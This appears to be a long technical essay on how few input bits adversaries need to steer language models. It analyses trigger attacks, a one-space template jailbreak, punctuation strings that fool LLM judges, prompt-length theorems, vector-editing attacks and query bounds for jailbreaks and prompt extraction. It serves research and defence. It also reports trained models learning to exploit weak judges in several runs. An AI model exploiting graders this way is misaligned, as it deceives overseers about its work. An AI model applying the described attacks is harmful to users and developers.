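In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of how much a few tokens can change a model's output. They searched for short sequences that cause a particular error when added to any input, the text equivalent of the universal image changes described above. One trigger reduced a model's accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does follow. Another made a reading-comprehension model answer 72% of "why" questions with the same violent phrase, and a third made GPT-2 produce racist text after harmless openings. Finding the triggers required one model's weights, but they also worked on other models.

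A trigger of three words from a 50,000-word vocabulary carries 47 bits. Many early triggers were strings of unrelated words, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a follow-up that looks for natural-sounding triggers, notes that simple rules can detect these strings. Such a rule leaves the attacker fewer bits because it excludes most sequences.

A single character can be enough if the attacker can put it in the right place. Chat models receive the user's message inside a template that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding one space after this marker could stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They tested eight open models on 100 such requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase.

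| Model | Harmful replies, normal template | Harmful replies, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama2-7B | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who can only add the space or leave it out has a control budget of one bit. Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the way models split text into tokens. A space usually forms a single token with the word after it, so a space on its own is rare in training data. In a sample of web text, a lone space came before a number more often than before anything else. With the space added, the affected models tended to begin their reply with a number, as if starting a list, and a reply that begins as a list seldom turns into a refusal. The two Llama models made almost the same predictions with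 and without the space.

An ordinary user can't write after the marker, so the attacker would have to intercept the prompt or tamper with a template in a shared software library. Lin and colleagues present the result as a test of how fragile the training is, not as a practical attack. The count of harmful replies is also imprecise. It was right for 74 of 80 replies checked by hand, and characters other than the space more often produced gibberish, which can be miscounted as harmful because it contains no refusal phrase.

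Lin and colleagues also ran GCG on Vicuna-7B with a length of one token, so that it could choose from the whole vocabulary. The search missed the best answer. The five tokens it selected most often had success rates between 12% and 81%, compared with the 100% that the researchers had got by accident. The search targeted replies that open with a particular phrase of agreement, and a numbered list of harmful steps doesn't open that way.

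### Judges that accept a punctuation mark

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) studies a judge that receives a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and outputs YES if the response matches the reference. During training, each YES rewards the model that wrote the response. Zhao and colleagues noticed a flaw in this setup when one training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers, such as a phrase announcing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

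They then tested ten minimal responses, some just a blank space or a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. None of the responses contained an answer, so every YES was an error. The first column of figures in the table is for a single punctuation mark on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

| Judge | One punctuation mark, MATH | Average, all responses and sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
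| LLaMA3-70B | 91.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Claude-4 | 53.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Since a verdict is either YES or NO, the counting bound requires only one bit from an attacker who wants to choose it freely, and none from an attacker who always wants YES. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so the rates are not a guide to current models.

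As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge called Master-RM on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, which they labelled as wrong. It rejected nearly all of the ten responses, although none of them was in its training data, and still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the error rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help, and raised the average error rate of a smaller Qwen model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

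Voting may be a better defense when the voters are different models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one prompt-injection attack on judges succeeded 39% of the time against committees of three different models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. An attack on such a committee has to work on several models at once, whereas five verdicts from one model are likely to share its weaknesses.

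In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) confirmed the weakness on other judges and found many more strings that exploit it. They tested sequences of one to seven tokens that the judge model was likely to produce at the start of a response, rather than a hand-picked list, and kept those that turned a NO into a YES. In 22 of the 24 pairings of six general-purpose judges with four question sets, more than 90% of questions had at least one string in the collection that fooled the judge. That measure makes the attack look stronger than it is, because one collection held 936 strings and picking the right one for a question can take up to 9.9 bits. The median string worked on 30% of questions, so an attacker who already has the collection would often need less than two bits.

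The strings were much less effective when Li and colleagues added them to a complete wrong answer instead of using them as the whole response. Their success rate was 58.1% on one specialised judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on Master-RM. As the whole response, the new strings fooled Master-RM on up to 9.6% of questions, so the earlier remedy protects against unfamiliar strings, but not completely.

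*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, singles out the danger in training, where the model being graded can discover these responses without a deliberate attack. When Li and colleagues tested this with an unprotected 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model learned to exploit it in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on grade-school problems. After they fine-tuned the judge on examples of the strings, this happened in none of the 20 runs, although exploitation persisted in tests with a different trained model and a different judge.

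### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used short prompts to test what a model has memorised. Their adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly that text. They count a text as memorised if its ratio is above one. To estimate the ratio, they started GCG with a five-token prompt, removed a token after each success and added five after each failure.

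In one example, a prompt asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quotation, and two extra tokens were enough to make it produce a specific 16-word quotation. After the researchers added a standing instruction not to give famous quotations, the model refused a plain request, but about the same number of extra tokens still made it produce the quotation.

Two tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 30,000 carry 30 bits, while 16 freely chosen tokens carry 238. A two-token prompt can produce the 16-token quotation without breaking the counting bound, which limits how many different outputs the attacker can choose among. There are about 900 million two-token prompts, so they can produce at most 900 million different replies, a tiny fraction of the 30,000^16 possible 16-token texts. The quotation is one of the few they can produce because the model's weights already contain it. A model can also expand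 a short prompt without having memorised the output, for example when a user tells it to count from 1 to 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to random text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many texts of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one text in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 random strings and found no shorter prompt for any of them. Even a perfect search would have had at most about a 0.2% chance of finding one.

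Their result for news is more informative because counting alone doesn't determine it. Ordinary sentences make up a tiny part of all token sequences, so a model could in principle have short prompts for many of them. The search found none for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. By the same measure, Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations, and larger models in the same family had memorised more. GCG may have missed shorter prompts for the news sentences, but a random search without gradients gave the same overall pattern.

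An attacker may therefore need only a few tokens to make the model output text it has memorised, but to dictate new text, the attacker has to supply the bits that specify it. The next section covers Fort's measurements of how many output tokens an attacker can dictate for each token controlled.

### A length that is always enough

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how long a prompt has to be before it is certain that some prompt of that length brings out unwanted behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

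P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. It may be minute, but it must be above zero. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two theories. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so text that the bad component would be much more likely to write shifts the model towards it.

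Suppose that each sentence written by the bad component adds at least β to the natural logarithm of these odds on average, however long the text already is. This average is the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ for the next sentence. Over n sentences the average gain is at least βn, and some prompt must do at least as well as the average. For that prompt, the weight left on the good component is less than e^(−βn)/α. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), so a remaining weight of v can raise the expected score by at most 2v above the worst score guaranteed for the bad component. To bring the model within a tolerance t of that score, it is enough to have

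n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/t) + ln 2)/β sentences.

The paper's formula has ln 4 instead of ln 2, which makes little difference. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences.

For two kinds of behaviour in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 485 million, or 29 bits against it, and each sentence adds about 14.4 bits in its favour. Two sentences bring the odds to roughly even, and a third raises them to about 22,000 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. Over the whole range of estimates, the number of sentences needed is between two and seven.

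Some common defences make the attacker write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer samples m replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by (ln m)/β, which is 0.7 of a sentence for 1,000 replies and a β of 10. A standing instruction to behave well increases the required length by an amount roughly proportional to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good component, which the attacker has to outweigh.

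The mixture is a mild assumption, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts this way. A more demanding assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one by at least β, however long the text gets. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat on statements that express an unwanted trait, such as a lack of agreeableness, then used the result as the bad component and the original chat model as the good one. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the original stayed at about 20 per sentence as the prompts it wrote grew longer.

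In a second experiment, the original chat model represented the whole mixture. Its divergence from the badly behaved model now fell as the prompt grew, and it began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the length estimated from the curve. This is encouraging for the theory, but the chat model can't be both the good component and the whole mixture, so the two experiments can't describe the same mixture. They show that a few sentences of bad behaviour can prompt more of it from this model, but not that its output has the assumed structure. They also cover statements of opinion and temperament rather than, say, instructions for a crime.

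Safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, since the estimated β was about five times as large after training as before. If training doubled ln(1/α) while raising β fivefold, the prompt length guaranteed to be enough would fall by about 60%. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

Their theorem gives a length at which some prompt must work, but shorter prompts may work too, as they acknowledge in an appendix. That length grows as α shrinks, but this doesn't support their suggestion that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. A lower bound would require a cap on how much evidence any one sentence or token can supply, and β is only an average over text that the bad component would typically write. A single token that the good component almost never produces could outweigh all 29 bits.

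## Is there a fixed ratio between bits controlled and bits dictated?

The attacks in the last two sections needed very different amounts of input relative to their output. Ten prompt tokens often failed to force a single arbitrary token, while two were enough to elicit a memorised 16-word quotation. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, proposed that for arbitrary outputs the two amounts are roughly proportional, with a ratio that varies little between models. This ratio, the attack resistance χ, is the number of input bits an attacker must control for each output bit they dictate. If χ were constant, a developer could use the size of the input an attacker controls to calculate how much text the attacker can dictate.

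### The scaling law

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and its later layers work only with these vectors. Just after this conversion, Fort's attacker can add anything to the vectors of the first a tokens, and wants the model to continue the text with a chosen sequence of t tokens. The model always outputs the most likely next token.

Users of a chat service can't edit vectors, but outsiders might be able to in systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, or that insert encoded images among the text tokens. An attacker who chooses only an image's pixels can reach only the vectors that the image encoder can produce.

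The proposed law is that the longest sequence the attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of vectors they control:

t_max = κ × a

The attack multiplier *κ* is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per vector, and it has to come from experiments on each model. An attacker may control only a fraction *f* of the numbers in each of the *a* vectors, or may need one edit to work in *n* contexts at once with a different target in each (a multi-attack, like the one on images described earlier). The attacker can then dictate *κfa/n* tokens in each context.

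The resistance follows from counting bits on both sides. If the computer stores each number in p bits, one vector gives the attacker dp bits. Specifying κ tokens from a vocabulary of V takes κ log2 V bits. If each output bit costs χ input bits, then dp = χ × κ log2 V, so

χ = dp / (κ log2 V).

The smallest model in the open Pythia series, pythia-70m, has 512 numbers per vector at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each output token takes 15.6 bits. With a measured κ of 24.2, one vector dictates 378 bits, and χ is 8,192/378, or 21.7.

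### How constant is it?

Fort drew the tokens of both the context and the target at random from the vocabulary, so the model could not guess the target. For each combination of a and t, Fort adjusted the edit for 300 steps with the standard optimizer Adam. The score was the share of target tokens the model then predicted correctly when given the correct earlier tokens. This share falls as the target gets longer, and t_max is the target length at which a curve fitted to the share crosses 50%.

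On pythia-1.4b, the number of tokens dictated grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. One vector dictated 124 tokens, two dictated 262, four dictated 511 and eight dictated 910. A single vector shared across eight contexts dictated about 17 tokens in each, or 134 in total.

The last column of the table, which follows from the others, gives the output bits dictated per number edited.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) | Bits dictated per number |
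|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-70m | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| pythia-160m | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| pythia-410m | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 1.07 |
| pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 0.98 |
| pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 0.64 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 0.33 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | 0.60 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 0.55 |

Fort describes χ as remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25. That fits the Pythia models, which range from 15 to 25, but not Phi-1, at 49. If χ were constant, dividing κ by d would remove the differences between models. But three of the models have the same d, 2,048, and their values of κ differ by a factor of three. Dividing by d reduces the ratio of the highest value to the lowest from 5.3 to 1.7 within the Pythia series, but only from 5.3 to 3.3 across all eight models.

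The ratio also depends on how far the edited vector is from the target. On pythia-70m, putting up to about 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, the multiplier fell to about 8, which raises χ to about 66.

### What counting proves

The counting bound from the first section implies that χ is at least 1. An attacker who controls a vectors has adp bits, and needs at least t log2 V bits to be able to dictate any of the V^t possible sequences exactly. For pythia-70m, no attack that controls one vector can therefore dictate more than 524 arbitrary tokens.

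Any ratio above 1 is an empirical measurement. The 21.7 figure is what one optimizer achieved in 300 steps, and a better search could only lower it. A developer who divided an attacker's bits by 21.7 to get a safe limit on dictated text would be relying on attackers having no better search.

Even the floor applies only to an attacker who wants to be able to choose any output. The memorised quotation took two prompt tokens for 16 output tokens, a ratio of 0.13.

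Fort's definition of success also complicates the ratio. At t_max about half of the target tokens are wrong, and a reader of the output wouldn't know which ones, yet the formula for χ counts all 15.6 bits of every token. To get half of a random sequence right, an edit must supply at least 6.8 bits per target token, which is 7.8 for the half that are right minus 1 for the uncertainty about which they are. By this stricter count, the experiment on pythia-70m shows that one vector delivers at least 165 bits, not 378, and the ratio could be as high as 50. The same correction weakens the theorem, because with a 50% threshold, counting proves only that χ is at least 0.44.

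### Bits available and bits used

Many of the 8,192 bits that an attacker controls in a pythia-70m vector may have no effect. Changing the last binary digit of a stored number usually doesn't change the output, and Fort thinks it very likely that the model doesn't use all 16 bits of each number. If only four bits of each number mattered, χ would be 5.4. If the same attack worked equally well on a copy of the model with 32-bit numbers, χ would double to 43, although the model would be no harder to attack. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on p. Each edited number dictates between a third of a bit and about one bit.

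A high χ can also mean that many settings produce the same sequence. Suppose the 2^8,192 settings of one vector were divided evenly among the 2^378 sequences that it can dictate. Each sequence would then have 2^7,814 settings, and steering the model to a particular sequence would take 378 bits of selection. The other 7,814 bits would be redundant, which makes a working edit easier to find. A χ of about 20 therefore doesn't imply that an attacker with fewer than 20 bits is harmless. The attack in the previous section that added a single space succeeded with only one bit.

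### Attacks with tokens instead of vectors

Fort also tested an attacker who can only replace tokens. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so χ is the number of input tokens needed per output token. The test used pythia-70m with 40 random tokens of context, and a greedy search chose replacements one position at a time from the whole vocabulary. At the 50% threshold, forcing one token took 11.7 replacements, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. The weighted average is 8.3 input tokens per output token.

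If an input bit had the same effect in both kinds of attack, the multiplier for tokens divided by the multiplier for vectors would be log2 V/(dp), or 0.002. The measured ratio is 0.12/24.2, or 0.005. Fort considers this a surprisingly good match for such a simple theory, since the two multipliers differ by a factor of 200 and the prediction is off by a factor of only 2.6.

The comparison is weaker support than it looks, because the factor of 2.6 is 21.7 divided by 8.3 and so adds nothing to the two values of χ. The comparison also depends on p. If about six of the 16 bits in each number mattered, the two values would agree, and if three mattered, the error would be in the opposite direction.

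The greedy search probably overstates the number of tokens needed. It fixes the first token before it considers the second, so it misses tokens that work only in combination. For eight positions, it examines about 400,000 of 2^125 candidates. The gradient-guided search of Bhargava and colleagues succeeded about twice as often when the target was a likely token as when it was an arbitrary one, so a ratio measured on random targets can't be applied to likely ones.

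### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran nearly the same experiment, but to find out how much text a single vector can store. They put one adjustable vector in front of a text and, without changing the model, optimized the vector until the model reproduced the text, for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens, again given the correct earlier ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book.

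This is 12 times the highest multiplier in the table above, but counting tokens is misleading here because the model can predict much of a book without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the reduction in cross-entropy, which they call information gain. A token to which the model gives probability q takes log2(1/q) bits to encode. The information gain is the total number of bits for the whole text without the vector, minus the total with it.

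The kind of text hardly changed the number of bits saved. The Llama-3.1-8B vector saved 4,866 bits on books, 4,769 on fan fiction published after the model's training, and 4,541 on random dictionary words, although it could store only 792 tokens of the random words. The vector supplies a roughly fixed number of bits, which cover more tokens when the text is predictable. A token of a book took about 3 bits, compared with 15.6 for one of Fort's random tokens, so an attacker who wants ordinary English may be able to dictate several times as much text as κ implies.

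Dividing the bits in a vector by the bits it saved on random words gives a ratio that can be compared with χ. The next table lists this ratio for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Bits in one vector | Bits saved, books | Bits saved, random words | Ratio, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 396 | 501 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 793 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 40,960 | 740 | 1,026 | 39.9 |
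| Mamba-1.4B | 32,768 | 1,600 | 2,062 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 14.4 |

The ratio for Pythia-1.4B is 29.6, between the 16.3 that Fort reports and the 37 that follows from the stricter count of half-right sequences. Cross-entropy has its own bias, because some of the saving may come from a general hint, such as that the text is a list of unrelated words, rather than from the words themselves.

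The three models with 32,768 bits per vector have ratios between 14.5 and 29.6, so vector size again explains only part of the difference. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training lets the newer models use more of the vector. If so, χ may fall as models improve, and an attacker could dictate more bits with the same input.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. This growth probably can't stay linear indefinitely. For the related task of memorising pairs of inputs and outputs, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of pairs a model can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and never exceeds a fixed limit however long the prompt is.

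### The ratio depends on the search and the model

Both experiments gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, which an attacker can't do once the model is writing on its own. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of runs in which Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly with this help and 0.4% without it. The few errors made with help fell almost entirely on the first two tokens, so without help every later token followed from a wrong beginning.

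To fix this, they lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when the optimizer could no longer find a vector that reproduced all of it. One vector still made Llama-3.1-8B write an average of 1,438 tokens without error, so a single vector can dictate a long text exactly. The model doesn't need to be fed its own earlier output either. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two vectors to produce hundreds of accurate tokens in a single pass through the model.

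Tarasov and colleagues also showed how much a measured capacity depends on the optimizer. On Pythia-1.4B, the information gain was 581 bits with the smallest learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) they tried and 1,737 with the largest. At 16 bits per number, these correspond to ratios of 56 and 19 for the same model and texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, searching within a subspace of 64 dimensions raised the gain to 5,694 bits, for a ratio of 11.5. The threefold spread on Pythia-1.4B is nearly as wide as the spread between the highest and lowest χ in Fort's table, so some of the differences between models there may reflect how well 300 steps of Adam suited each model.

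The ratio also depends on the model, even when the vector stays the same size. The researchers kept only the first few layers of a model, trained it briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the test. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens from a vector with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. The number of bits controlled per token dictated therefore fell by a factor of about 6.5 between one layer and 36, because the deeper model could reproduce more tokens from a vector of the same size.

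The distance between the vector and the passage to be reproduced may matter less than the pythia-70m result suggests. When Tarasov and colleagues placed up to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text between the two, SmolLM2-1.7B still reproduced about 360 tokens, slightly more than with nothing in between.

Many different vectors can also reproduce the same text. Starting from the same point with different learning rates, the optimizer reached vectors that reproduced the text equally well but were further from each other than from the starting point. This is direct evidence of the slack described above, though nobody has counted these vectors.

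### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

The scaling law grew out of an explanation for why adversarial attacks exist. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, an earlier version of the work, Fort (2023) attributed them to a mismatch between the dimension of the input an attacker controls and the dimension of the output they want to choose. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, and a classifier sorts it into one of only 1,000 classes. If the space of pictures divides into regions, one for each class, a typical picture should be close to the region of every other class, because there are so many directions to move in and so few classes. With more possible outputs than dimensions, most regions can't be neighbours, and the one the attacker wants may be far away.

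A fixed ratio is hard to test on image classifiers because the number of classes is always small. In a language model, a researcher can vary both the number of bits the attacker controls, by changing how many vectors are edited, and the number the attacker dictates, by changing the length of the target. A target of 1,000 tokens is one of about 2^16,000 possible "classes".

The hypothesis predicts that the dictated length will grow in proportion to the number of vectors, as the straight lines show, but so does any other explanation in which each vector delivers a fixed amount of information. The hypothesis also concerns how close other outputs are, and Fort's edits have no size limit, so the experiments show how much an attacker can dictate but not how small a change would be enough. The enlarged handwritten digits described earlier count against a simple version of the hypothesis, because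 they were hard to misclassify despite their many entries.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a newer version that uses the dimension of each class's region instead of that of the whole input. Their test also allowed a comparison with adversarially trained models. Fort expected adversarial training to change χ, but the eight language models in the table had only ordinary training.

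The researchers studied 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each one, they sampled inputs that the classifier assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, starting from random noise and following the gradient until the classifier was that confident. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied, using the participation ratio, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in all directions. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary classifier with a robust accuracy of 0%, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. More robust classifiers had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the best, and random noise lay further from their high-confidence regions.

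A correlation across 18 classifiers doesn't show that the lower dimension causes the robustness, since adversarial training could produce both. The measurements of distance and dimension also overlap. Random noise already varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a classifier becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples will have a measured dimension near 3,072 for that reason alone.

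## How much must an attacker learn before an attack works?

A working attack can be tiny but hard to find. The extra space that stopped Vicuna-7B from refusing is a one-bit choice, but Lin and colleagues found it by accident. Wolf and colleagues proved that some short prompt will work, but their theorem gives no way to find it. A defender may not be able to make working inputs longer, but can often make them harder to find by restricting how many queries outsiders can send and what each reply contains.

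### Guessing without feedback

If a fraction p of the allowed inputs work, an attacker who tries inputs at random needs 1/p tries on average. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so reducing the risk of total failure to ε takes about ln(1/ε)/p tries. For example, if one input in a thousand works, reducing that risk to 1 in 1,024 takes about 6,900 tries.

If each random try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of N tries works is at most Np. N tries therefore provide about log2 N bits of selection, which is 10 bits for a thousand tries and 20 for a million. Each additional bit requires twice as many tries. Guessing is practical when an attack needs 10 bits of selection, but it is hopeless for the 77 bits that random noise needed in the earlier linear example.

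An attacker who learns from replies can do far better than one who guesses at random. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one input in a thousand. A random guess is a badly chosen question because the answer is nearly always no. If one input in a thousand works, each answer provides only 0.011 bits on average.

### A claimed minimum number of queries

*Bits Leaked per Query*, by Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin of the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, offers a formula for how many queries any attacker must make. T is what the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds or what a hidden prompt contains, and Z is everything the attacker observes in one reply. For an error probability of ε, the claimed minimum is

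log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries, where I(Z;T) is the mutual information in bits per query.

The experiments covered seven models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models) and three tasks: extracting the developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking the model, and recovering text that the model had been trained to forget. In the four disclosure settings, the attacker saw output tokens alone, tokens with their probabilities, tokens with the model's visible reasoning, or all of these together. Two adaptive attacks, GCG and PAIR, used each reply to choose the next query. PAIR has a second language model refine the prompt. A third, non-adaptive attack only paraphrased a fixed list of requests.

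Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the output tokens, about a hundred when they could see token probabilities, and a few dozen when they could see the model's reasoning. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to I, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a slope of −1. The average slopes for the adaptive attacks were between −1.03 and −0.97 on all seven models. For paraphrasing, they were between −0.32 and 0.26. This is expected, because paraphrasing ignores the extra signals and so can't get faster when a provider discloses them.

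### Testing the formula on a single bit

If T is the result of a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it, then I is 1 bit, and an attacker who reads that reply is never wrong. The formula still requires ten queries for an error of 1/1024, so the theorem is false as stated.

The proof starts soundly, with Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a hidden value from a given amount of information. An attacker who guesses a fair binary T wrongly with probability ε still has up to h(ε) bits of uncertainty about it, where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The replies must have supplied the rest. If no reply supplies more than I bits, then

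N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

At ε = 1/1024, h(ε) is 0.011, so the attacker needs at least 0.989/I queries. For the coin toss that means one query, which is correct. Kaneko and Baldwin then observe that h(ε) is less than log2(1/ε) and wrongly conclude that N × I is at least log2(1/ε). Because Fano's inequality subtracts h(ε), their observation shows only that N × I is at least 1 − log2(1/ε), which is negative for any ε below one half and so doesn't limit N.

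Fano's own bound never exceeds 1/I, however small ε gets. When replies are noisy, an attacker needs more queries to be more certain, but mutual information does not determine how many more. Suppose each reply independently reports T correctly 90% of the time, so I is 0.531 bits. The table compares the two supposed minimums with the number of queries that two simple strategies need.

| Bound or strategy | Queries for an error of at most 1/1024 |
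|---|---|
| Minimum from Fano's inequality | 2 |
| Stop when one answer leads by four | 5 on average |
| Take the majority of a fixed number of replies | 9 |
| Minimum claimed in *Bits Leaked per Query* | 19 |

Both strategies beat the claimed minimum. If the attacker fixes the number of queries in advance, the error shrinks at a rate called the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily the two distributions of replies can be told apart, which is 0.74 bits per query here. If the attacker may stop early, the rate is the KL divergence between the same distributions, 2.54 bits per query. The paper's second theorem, which is meant to show that attackers can reach the minimum, treats mutual information as the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. That would make it 2.54 bits in this example, but mutual information with a coin toss can't exceed 1 bit.

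The formula is more accurate when each reply carries almost no information. As the share of correct replies falls towards one half, the Chernoff information approaches I and the KL divergence approaches 4I. The formula is then roughly right for an attacker who fixes the number of queries in advance, and about four times too high for one who stops early. The number of queries can therefore be roughly proportional to 1/I even though the bound is false, so a measured slope of −1 doesn't confirm the theorem.

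For long secrets the formula errs in the other direction, giving a lower bound that is true but too weak. If T is one of K equally likely strings, Fano's inequality gives a bound of ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1)/I queries. For a random 1,000-bit secret and an error probability of 1/1024, that is about 998/I, roughly a hundred times the formula's 10/I.

The theorem and its proof are unchanged in the version of *Bits Leaked per Query* published at the NeurIPS conference.

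A single free-text reply can reveal many bits of a secret. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) sent one query to GPT-5.4 and could then recover private data from an assistant's memory, such as a phone number, within 20 guesses in 69% of cases. A random ten-digit number has about 33 bits, and choosing among 20 candidates takes 4.3 bits, so a reply that narrows the number to 20 candidates supplies about 29 bits.

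### Learning that an attack works and making it work

In the jailbreak experiments, T was a flag that a safety classifier computed from the model's reply. Anyone who can read the whole reply can in principle compute the flag, so I(Z;T) equals the flag's entropy. For a given set of replies, disclosing token probabilities can't increase it. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I(Z;T) by training a small network to detect the dependence between Z and T. Higher estimates may mean that the flag was easier for the network to detect from richer signals, or that better-informed attacks succeeded more often.

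More frequent success alone would produce something like the reported pattern. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,000 queries, and its flag has an entropy of 0.011 bits. One that works once in 100 tries needs about 100 queries, and its flag has an entropy of 0.081 bits. On log-log axes, the line between these points has a slope of −1.18, even if neither attacker learns anything from the replies.

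Another problem with the formula is that ε is the probability of guessing T wrongly, while a defender cares about whether an attacker can get a harmful reply. If a model always refuses, anyone can predict the flag correctly without a single query, but that doesn't help them get a harmful reply. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes adversaries who infer information from those who force a particular output. As a defence against inference, it proposes returning empty replies at random, which limits how much forbidden information leaks on average.

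A correct bound for forcing an output starts from what the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker is unsure how the model behaves, and let p be the chance that their best input works before they have sent any query. To raise that chance to s, the replies must supply at least

s × log2(1/p) − h(s) bits.

This follows from the data-processing inequality. If the attacker's final input were independent of the model's unknown details, it would work with probability at most p. The information in the model's replies limits how far the actual probability of success can rise above p.

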